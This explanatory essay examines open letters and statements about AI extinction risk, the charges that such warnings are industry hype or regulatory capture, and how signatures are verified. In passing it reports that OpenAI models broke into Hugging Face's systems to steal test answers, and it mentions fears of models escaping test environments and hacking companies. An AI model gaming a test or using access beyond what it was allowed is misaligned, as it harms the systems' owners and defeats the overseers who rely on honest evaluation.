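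Project Steve is also a list of names supporting a true claim, so the three cases don't show that lists usually mislead. The joke works because it lets readers estimate how many scientists are missing from the list. Readers can't make that estimate from the extinction statement, because it doesn't show how many researchers read it and declined to sign. A survey is a much better way to find out.

We also can't learn much from the lack of an equally prominent list on the other side. A researcher who thinks extinction is very unlikely has nothing urgent to ask of anyone, and so has little reason to collect signatures. When VentureBeat asked Cho in 2023 whether he would write his own letter, he said it would be ridiculous to publish one declaring that there is "absolutely no way" a rogue AI will turn everyone into paperclips.

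## The view that the warnings are industry self-promotion

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 extinction statement and continued building AI. Many critics conclude that the warnings are good for business, and they make three charges. The hype charge is that calling a product dangerous advertises its power. The regulatory capture charge is that frightened governments write rules that favor the biggest companies. The bad-faith charge is that these executives would stop building AI if they believed their own warnings.

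Only the bad-faith charge accuses anyone of insincerity. An executive who sincerely fears extinction can still attract investors by talking about it, or support a law that also ruins a competitor.

### Hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Richard Seymour quotes this definition in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Vinsel was mainly annoyed with academics and journalists. For example, a writer who warns that an app can control people's minds believes the company's advertising but disapproves of what it describes.

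Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues made a similar complaint about the pause letter within days of its release in March 2023. FLI had cited their research on language models in support of the letter. They replied that talk of "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the software could do, and that governments should regulate harms that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers. Their argument about what to regulate first is reasonable, but the charge of exaggeration has weakened since then. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found security flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

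Newer versions of the hype charge target the companies. The media scholar Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement. If AI can end civilisation, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He argues that AI companies need enormous investment, so they must convince investors that the technology is extremely powerful, and nothing makes it sound more powerful than the claim that it could end civilisation.

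Serazio has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, and some of what he found counts against the charge of self-promotion. The commercials show AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters, and the themes he mentions include empowerment and efficiency. If fear of extinction sold subscriptions, companies would presumably use it in their advertising. His argument applies better to investors and job applicants, whose decisions depend on what they expect AI to become.

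Seymour thinks the people warning about extinction are sincere but confused about goals. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so researchers who describe its behaviour as goal-seeking aren't justified in treating those goals as causes that could produce further goals, such as staying switched on. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a test, and the break-in happened whether or not the models "really" wanted the answers.

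### Regulatory capture

Rules usually cost a large company proportionally less than a small one. Suppose a government required every AI developer to pay for $20 million of safety tests. That would be about 0.1% of the $16.8 billion that Anthropic took in during the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). It would be 40% of the funding of a start-up that had raised $50 million, so a large company might reasonably regard the tests as a bargain.

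Andrew Ng made the charge in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, and were spreading fear of extinction to bring in rules that would damage it. The same week, LeCun accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, and said that scientists like Hinton and Bengio were giving the lobbyists ammunition.

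Hinton replied to Ng that the theory of a big-tech conspiracy didn't fit his decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good defense of Hinton himself but does less to defend the companies, because lobbyists can use an honest professor's fears. LeCun had already allowed for that in his remark about ammunition.

Two years later David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of the technology. Sacks also objected to Anthropic's support for state regulation.

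All three accusers had financial interests of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away its models while its main rivals sold theirs. Ng invested in AI start-ups, and Sacks was a venture capitalist. These interests don't make them wrong about the companies, but anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he has a financial interest should be equally suspicious of people who would lose money if governments believed him.

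The economist Bruce Yandle described a pattern in 1983 that fits the dispute better than a conspiracy does. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful, and bootleggers liked the same laws because Sunday closing got rid of legal competition. The two groups didn't have to plot together. A list of signatories that includes both retired professors and chief executives could work the same way, and the professors' sincerity would not be evidence about the executives' motives.

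The charge of regulatory capture is easiest to assess by looking at the particular rule a company wants. The charge is weak if the rule exempts small developers and binds the company asking for it, and much stronger if the rule falls mainly on rivals. AI companies have lobbied over bills of both kinds.

### They could just stop

The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky wrote in July 2026, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A factory owner who thought his product had a 10% chance of killing everyone would surely close the factory.

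The companies usually answer that stopping alone would be useless, because a competitor would carry on. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The scores below are made up, and higher is better.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. Two companies can therefore keep racing even though both hate it, and each would welcome an agreement that bound them both.

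Competitive pressure explains why ordinary profit-seeking companies don't stop. It is a weaker defence of people who claim to fear extinction, because they should care about more than their company's success. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% with everyone racing and 9% if one company drops out. Dropping out would save 80 million lives on average, which matters more than market share. A sincere executive can justify continuing only by believing that quitting wouldn't reduce the danger, or would increase it because less careful people would take the lead.

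Most of these executives probably believe that. Seymour notes that it was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. But outsiders can hardly check it, and it is a very convenient belief. Hinton called a similar thought "the normal excuse" when he applied it to himself.

The companies also have more choice than the table allows. Axios reported that the Hugging Face break-in led OpenAI to pause its model training, and the company survived. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so a long pause would now be very expensive for it, but the company chose to sign those contracts.

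### "Pacing the Frontier"

Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) by 2 August 2026, five days after its release. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

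The signers weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was why so many people could sign. A researcher could want a way to slow down without thinking it was time to use it. Some people who fear extinction found the letter's wording much too soft.

Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) described the signatories as verified. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 267 who didn't give their names publicly. Readers have to trust the organisers' verification that those 267 people exist and work where the list puts them.

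| Company | Signatories on the first day | Share of the list | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |

The last column comes from the researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced. Trask divided slightly later counts by staff numbers from LinkedIn. His Google estimate is especially rough because he used about 10,000 employees, far fewer than Google's whole staff, although the signatories include at least one person from Google Cloud.

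Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. A supporter would say that worried people choose to work at Anthropic, while a cynic would say that the company has the most to gain from a reputation for worrying. Either explanation would lead to a higher rate, so the difference can't show which is right.

The corporate endorsements make the signatures less informative. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the letter publicly, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An Anthropic employee who signed may have been sincere, but signing took no courage because she was agreeing with her chief executive, several of the company's founders and its press office.

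Meta's 62 signatories are more interesting because they were not repeating their company's position. On the day the letter came out, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained that rival labs' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", The Next Web reported. He also said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway, though he is too senior to risk much by doing so.

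Critics raised all three charges against the letter in some form. The Next Web also quoted the economist Christian Catalini, who doubted that China would hold back just because American labs did. The signatories had partly answered him by asking for an international effort and writing that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They gave Sinofsky the same answer. Nolan reported that experts think a company can't credibly slow down by itself, and that the labs want a neutral body to verify that everyone follows the same rules.

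The third objection was that big companies were trying to keep competitors from catching up. But limits on the most advanced AI would bind the leaders first and give everyone else time to catch up. The suspicion fits another of Anthropic's requests better. The day before the letter came out, Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train a model on the output of a stronger one. Those measures would mainly affect Chinese companies, whose cheap open models compete with Anthropic's. They would certainly benefit Anthropic, though there may also be good security reasons for them.

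OpenAI's position is the hardest to take at face value. Microsoft had organised the open-models letter that Jensen Huang was promoting that month, and 235 companies signed it. Willison notes that OpenAI added its name later. OpenAI had therefore endorsed both spreading powerful AI widely and preparing to slow its development, and neither endorsement obliged it to do anything.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the share sale

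Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned and left the industry. He wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views within two days.

His criticism of his employers was narrower than many readers assumed. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

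Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, putting the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior AI employees tend to be more worried. Both men had signed the July letter.

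Anthropic was about to go public in a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people widely saw Hubinger's post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Seymour called the post an officially sanctioned statement. The Next Web described the figure as Hubinger's personal estimate and said Anthropic had not responded to the resignation.

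Coxon's case fits the marketing theory poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had just accused that company, too, of gambling with people's lives. He did gain an enormous audience, which can be very valuable to a young man looking for a new career, but few people would seek fame by giving up shares in a company that was about to go public.

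Coxon's exit was also more complete than some earlier ones. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, then joined Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Leike's post got 6.1 million views and points out that Coxon's far larger audience doesn't make his claim more credible.

Hubinger is a harder case, because he stayed at Anthropic. But his statement was a poor way to sell shares. Anthropic's reputation depends on being the careful company, and he had just said publicly that it had no plan for the most important part of the job. American securities rules also limit how a company can promote itself before a listing, so a deliberate publicity campaign would have been legally reckless.

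The episode soon caused trouble for Anthropic. Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering a year earlier. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that he now wrote that its share sale must be paused until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims. Even if the warnings were a sales tactic, a pause would make them costly for Anthropic.

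The prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October better shows how the company talks about extinction when money is at stake. In it, the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages cover threats to the business. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

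Companies list risks in a prospectus largely so that shareholders can't sue them later for hiding something, so the mention of existential risk in Anthropic's filing is not necessarily hype. Most of the risk section covers ordinary matters such as lawsuits and competition. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic had played the danger down. He found that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. If Anthropic believed that fear of extinction sold shares, it would probably have said more about the risk.

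In its filing, Anthropic did advertise the capability that people fear. Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic had also dropped a promise to pause unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind.

On 18 November, the day before trading was due to begin, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published the "MisAnthropic Statement". The signatories accused Anthropic of using its safety branding to attract investors, and objected that it warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first". CAIS had welcomed Amodei's signature in 2023. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories including Max Tegmark, Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Tegmark fears extinction from AI and Pinker has long dismissed that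 risk, so people don't need to agree about the danger to distrust the company. Three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians also signed, though they have no special insight into Anthropic's motives.

### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

People who exaggerate a warning for effect should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon reported the opposite, that executives soften their language for the press and admit to more fear in private, and Marks's remark about senior staff suggests the same. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) likewise found the dozens of insiders its reporters had spoken to over several months "increasingly spooked". All of this is still testimony from people in the industry or from reporters who rely on them. Internal company emails released under court order would be much better evidence.

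It also helps to know whether someone was worried before they had anything to sell. Krueger told Canadian MPs that the publicity-stunt theory was "demonstrably false", because these concerns are decades older than OpenAI and Anthropic. He accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product, but thought they were mostly desperate for someone to defuse the race. Victoria Krakovna helped to found FLI in 2014 and signed the July 2026 letter as a researcher at Google, so her concern, at least, did not come from her employer's marketing. However, a company can still take up an old and sincere worry because it has become useful.

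A company that agrees to binding limits on its own most advanced models gives better evidence of sincerity than one that asks for limits on everyone's models at some later date, because a sacrifice is harder to fake. "Pacing the Frontier" will be a better test if the US government ever builds the tools. Companies that meant what they endorsed should then accept a slowdown even when they are ahead, while those that endorsed it for strategic reasons will object to the details.

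Readers can also test this view by discounting every signatory with a financial stake. The 2023 statement would still have signatures from Hinton, Russell and many other academics, but "Pacing the Frontier" would have none, since only employees of AI companies could sign it. Despite their worse incentives, insiders usually have better information. These employees can see models that nobody outside has used, and they can more easily judge how close their companies are to automating research.

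A warning that fails all these tests is still not evidence of safety. If a company would say that its product might kill everyone whether or not that was true, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a reader should ignore it. The company's motive would be a reason to think the danger is imaginary, as some critics argue, only if companies were more likely to issue such warnings when there is no danger.

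Self-interested companies have supported rules against real dangers before. Chemicals called CFCs were thinning the ozone layer when DuPont, the world's largest maker of them, came out in favour of international limits in 1986. Critics suspected that the company expected to dominate the market for substitutes, and they may well have been right.

Nobody can measure the chance of extinction from AI the way scientists could measure the ozone layer without asking DuPont, but outsiders can check some of what the AI companies report. For example, Hugging Face detected and contained the July break-in by itself and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests.

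## The view that the statements say too little

Some critics of the letters think the danger is much greater than the signatories admit. They agree with Hinton and Bengio that AI could kill everyone, and they complain that organisers keep publishing texts too mild for that danger. The usual defence is that fewer people would have signed a blunter text.

### Five candidates and three drafts

Everyone an organiser approaches has a strongest text that he or she would sign. A signatory has to accept the whole text, so each added claim loses the people who reject it. Suppose an organiser has three drafts, each adding something to the one before:

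- Draft 1: Governments should pay for more research on AI safety.
- Draft 2: They should do this because AI could cause human extinction.
- Draft 3: They should also ban superintelligence until somebody knows how to control it.

| Candidate | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who thinks extinction is far-fetched | signs | refuses | refuses |
| Chief executive of an AI company | signs | signs | refuses |
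| Researcher at the same company | signs | signs | refuses |
| Turing laureate | signs | signs | signs |
| Veteran campaigner | signs | signs | signs |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 2 |

By moving from draft 1 to draft 2, the organiser loses only the professor's signature and gets a text about extinction. Draft 3 also loses the chief executive, whose name would have made the headlines. An organiser who wants to refute the claim that extinction risk is science fiction should probably choose draft 2, but one who wants a ban has to ask for it in the text.

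People can also refuse a text because it is too weak. Suppose the campaigner thinks draft 1 would mislead the public about the danger and won't sign it. Draft 1 then gets four names, as many as draft 2, but says less. In economists' terms, draft 1 is no longer on the Pareto frontier, the set of options you can't improve in one way without making them worse in another.

### Yudkowsky refuses to sign

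Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and had been warning the industry about AI for about twenty years, refused to sign the March 2023 pause letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that he respected the people who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than none, but that the letter was "asking for too little to solve" the problem.

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". Nobody would survive a failure, so the first attempt has to work. He thought making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years, in which case a six-month pause would provide less than 2% of the time needed.

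He called instead for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters, cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. They would track every specialised chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, they should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

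Friends had told Yudkowsky that when people outside the industry first heard about the extinction risk from AI, they often said maybe nobody should build such a machine. He thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear how bad the situation was, and that it was dishonest to tell them a six-month pause would fix it.

Within two days, Yudkowsky added two notes to the article because some readers accused him of calling for violence and others thought he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to join. He had not proposed such strikes. But readers often seize on the most extreme sentence in a text, and it is hard to imagine several hundred professors and executives agreeing to defend one about airstrikes. Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to adopt his plan either.

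According to Mowshowitz, Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, preferred Yudkowsky's article to the pause letter but signed the letter as a step in the right direction. His colleague Yudkowsky shared his view of the danger but disagreed about signing. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a discussion of the article, one commenter sided with Soares, arguing that even an imperfect letter helps people learn what others think. The commenter most wanted a letter in which signatories supported shutting down AI programmes only if enough other countries and companies did the same. That condition would make a strong request easier to sign, since nobody would have to stop alone.

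Zvi Mowshowitz didn't sign the pause letter but was glad at first that it existed. By October 2025 he thought he had been wrong. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he complains that opponents had spent years using the letter to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if all of them had wanted a pause in 2023. He believes the letter also weakened the extinction statement published two months later. If so, publishing a strong letter can make things harder for people with a milder one.

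### Soares goes through the employees' letter

Soares was much harder on "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI company employees. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and criticised it clause by clause. Mowshowitz, who admired the letter, reproduced Soares's comments and answered them.

| Wording in the letter | Soares's comment | Mowshowitz's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A better future "is not guaranteed" | Engineers wouldn't talk this way about a bridge that might collapse | Agreed that this was the softest sentence |
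| "To realize AI's potential" | Treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care | Too harsh, though "potential upside" would have been better |
| Time to "develop security measures, and strengthen oversight" | Neither will hold a superintelligence that improves itself | Both are necessary, even if they aren't enough |
| "Building on work already underway" | Pretends that the companies have things under control | Pitches the request to the White House as part of existing policy |
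| "deliberately pace" | A weasel word | A very good choice of word |

Soares liked the sentence about AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. His most serious complaint was about the phrase "emerging risks". He suspected that readers would think of models breaking out of their test environments and hacking other companies, while many of the employees who signed meant to warn about extinction from machines that could eventually replace humanity.

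Mowshowitz replied that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", and he approved. A researcher who fears extinction and one who fears cyberattacks can both want governments to have a way to slow AI development, and neither should have to decide which danger is worse before asking for it.

The wording also attracted signatories who disagreed about the request itself. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes some of their posted comments. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberately pacing AI would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the US government stepped in, although he had just signed a request for that government's help.

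Soares proposed replacing the passage about buying time with one saying that society "may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz liked this version better, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatories. He judged the published letter to be on the Pareto frontier. He may well be right, but outsiders can't check without knowing who turned down which drafts.

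### Whether mild requests look suspicious

Soares also thinks a mild text makes people less likely to believe in the danger. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he discusses SB 1047, a failed California bill that he says would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He asks why they would propose annual reports if they believed everyone might die, and he thinks people notice the mismatch and find it "fishy". Politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance then discussed AI regulation as a threat to American competitiveness or a gift to big companies, not as a way to prevent extinction.

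A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill thought that it failed because it was slightly too controversial, and that watering it down a little more might have saved it. Soares admits that the bill's failure fits both his friend's explanation and his own.

Soares offers better evidence from the endorsements he and Yudkowsky collected for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is as blunt as its title. They approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials and people working in AI whom they approached declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it in public. The blunt text persuaded some impressive people but lost public endorsements, as defenders of mild texts would expect. Soares was also promoting the book when he described these responses.

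He advises asking a dismissive listener what they know that the Nobel laureates, the most cited researchers and the heads of the AI labs don't. It's a good question, but it is much easier to ask because the heads of three leading labs signed a 22-word statement that proposed no policy.

### A ban on superintelligence, with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, made a far stronger request and still had very broad support. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that governments should lift only once most scientists agree that companies will build it safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supports going ahead.

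The 2023 extinction statement asked for no particular policy. The 2025 statement is nearly the opposite. It mentions extinction only in its introductory paragraph, at the end of a list of worries that starts with people becoming economically obsolete, so someone who cares only about jobs or civil liberties can sign it.

The conditions are demanding. Scientists as eminent as Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether there is much to fear, so a broad consensus on safety could take decades, and the statement doesn't specify how to measure it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's blog doubted that any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Stuart Russell made the request sound much milder. FLI's launch announcement, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in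 the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His description is strange because the statement's main demand is a prohibition.

The AI executives evidently read the statement as a ban. Max Tegmark offered it to the chief executive of every US frontier AI company, and none signed, although Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had both signed an earlier one in 2023. In a post quoted in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Tegmark mentions someone at a leading company who would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark invited such people to email him a promise to sign if five or ten of their colleagues did. The strongest statement a person will sign therefore depends partly on who else is signing and who employs them.

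The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the signatories had left out the hard part, which was how to enforce the prohibition. He thought any real policy for doing so "would not feel nice to sign" because, as Mowshowitz understood him, it would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. Scott Alexander answered that people can establish that they share a goal before they write the plans. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners against child labour didn't begin by defining "child" and "labour". Ball replied, fairly, that child labour laws are far easier to enforce.

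Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said never to build superintelligence. The clause about proving it safe first bothered him because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, was surprised, because he assumed the authors had added the clause to win over people like Ball. Nine months later Ball, by then working at OpenAI, signed "Pacing the Frontier". He wrote that he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that "we need a plan" for how to do it.

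### Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and eight Nobel laureates

The Future of Life Institute's announcement counted five Nobel laureates at the launch, and its *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* counted eight by the end of the month. The scientists who signed include Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, another Turing laureate. But most of the Nobel laureates named in the announcement work in other fields. Frank Wilczek and John Mather are physicists, Daron Acemoğlu is an economist, and Beatrice Fihn led a Peace Prize-winning campaign against nuclear weapons.

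The other signatories are an even stranger mixture. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, signed, and so did Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan, the singer Kate Bush, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope on AI. Harrison Dupré, a reporter for Futurism, called the religious, media and technology figures "a staggeringly idiosyncratic array". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the royal couple and Bannon before Hinton.

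More than 15,000 people had signed by the end of the first day, and the total later passed 100,000, according to the Future of Life Institute. At least 5,000 of those names came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The Center for AI Safety, which had chosen a much narrower group in 2023, welcomed the mixture of signatories. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. It argued that critics used to dismiss the concern for lacking scientific and public support, and that the list showed opinions were changing.

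Whether the list's breadth helps depends on what the list is meant to show. Prince Harry has no special knowledge of whether engineers could control a superintelligence, so his name adds nothing to Hinton's on that question, and it gives reporters something easier to write about. But everyone who would have to live with superintelligence has a right to a say in whether companies build it, and Hinton's expertise doesn't give him a greater say than a singer. The statement's two conditions reflect this division, since one concerns scientists and the other concerns the public.

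Celebrities are a poor sample of the public. Bannon and Rice together are good evidence that opposition to superintelligence isn't confined to one party, but a poll better shows how common it is. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current lack of regulation. Tegmark inferred from the second figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because someone can want more regulation and still want to win the race.

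The dilution would matter less if FLI counted the experts separately, as it did for its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. FLI mentions that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed the superintelligence statement, but doesn't say how many.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Public support for a ban needn't come from fear of extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their possible worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). FLI's next big coalition focused on worries like the last two.

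In January 2026 about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in New Orleans. The meeting was so secret that nobody knew who else was coming until they walked in, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The group, which included conservative academics and trade unionists, ratified *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which FLI released on 4 March.

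Hardin's announcement for FLI, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), lists organisations before individuals. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. So far 313 organisations and 908 people have signed. Unlike a list of professors, a teachers' union has members who vote and staff who can lobby, though it has no special knowledge of neural networks.

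The declaration contains 33 principles, three more than the "menu of 30 potential interventions" that Dan Hendrycks had wanted to avoid in 2023. If 95% of candidates accepted each principle, independently of the others, only about 18% would accept all 33. FLI made the declaration easier to sign by asking for less agreement. In the version dated to the New Orleans meeting, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, still published its own statement alongside the declaration, supporting that spirit and adding eight demands about workers' rights and related matters.

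One of the 33 principles repeats the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, with the same two conditions. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of DeepMind who later led AI work at Microsoft, signed, but he agreed only with the spirit of the text, so his signature doesn't show that he wants the ban. Other principles cover chatbots that exploit children, government bailouts and labels for AI-generated content. The word "extinction" never appears, and a reader could finish the declaration without learning that anyone thinks AI might kill them.

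## What a signature shows about the person who signed

Readers of the Pro-Human declaration at least know that its signatories agreed only with its spirit. Most open letters give only a name and a job title, so readers have to guess whether the person really signed and how much of the text he or she believes. Both problems arose within days for FLI's March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

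### Altman, Gates, Xi, LeCun and Ja Rule

FLI dated the letter 22 March and put it under a press embargo, so journalists could see it but agreed not to report it yet. People signed through a form on FLI's website. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the embargo lifted, and pranksters began adding other people's names.

Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared at the top of the list before the official release. Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, found Altman's name especially surprising because Altman seemed to be telling his own company to stop training its next model. Gorrell emailed FLI, and its vice-president, Anthony Aguirre, replied that both signatures "were fake" and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. But after the embargo lifted, while the letter was spreading on Twitter, Altman's name reappeared, followed by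 the rapper Ja Rule's.

The early list also included Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Xi's entry was easy to doubt because it misspelled "People's Republic". LeCun's was more believable because he had signed FLI's 2015 letter. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported that he exposed the entry as false by writing on Twitter that he didn't support the new letter. Anyone who believed the list would have thought two of the three deep-learning laureates wanted a pause, when only Yoshua Bengio had signed.

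In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (31 March 2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed the early leak, saying that people had "maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish widely. It promised that the names at the top were now genuine. The leak explains the first false names, but not how Altman got back on the list after the release, when FLI had supposedly tightened its checks.

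By then FLI had stopped displaying new names. In a notice on the site, it attributed this to "high demand" and said that vetting needed to catch up, but didn't mention the false signatures. A Reuters journalist confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, had signed, and Max Tegmark vouched for the signatures of Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari. On 30 March Fortune (2023) noted that nobody from OpenAI had signed. Still, several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that some of the names shocked them, and that the list was so hard to vet that they "didn't trust any of it".

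All five known fake signatures used the names of famous people, which is probably why anyone noticed them. No reporter would have called to check on an invented lecturer at a real university, so the number of exposed fakes is a poor guide to how many there were.

### What each check can catch

The Future of Life Institute describes its current signature checks on its website, but it may have used weaker ones in March 2023. It applies the first three checks in this table to every signature it publishes. It also applies at least one of the last two to signatures it labels "verified".

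| Check | What it confirms | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Email confirmation | Somebody reads the inbox at that address | A prankster who opens an account in Bill Gates's name |
| Spam and duplicate filters | The entry doesn't look like junk or a repeat | One person with several addresses |
| Review by staff | The name and job look plausible | An invented lecturer at a real university |
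| Direct contact | The person told FLI that they signed | An impostor, if staff write to the address on the form |
| Public declaration | The person has said so where anyone can look | Very little, but few people make one |

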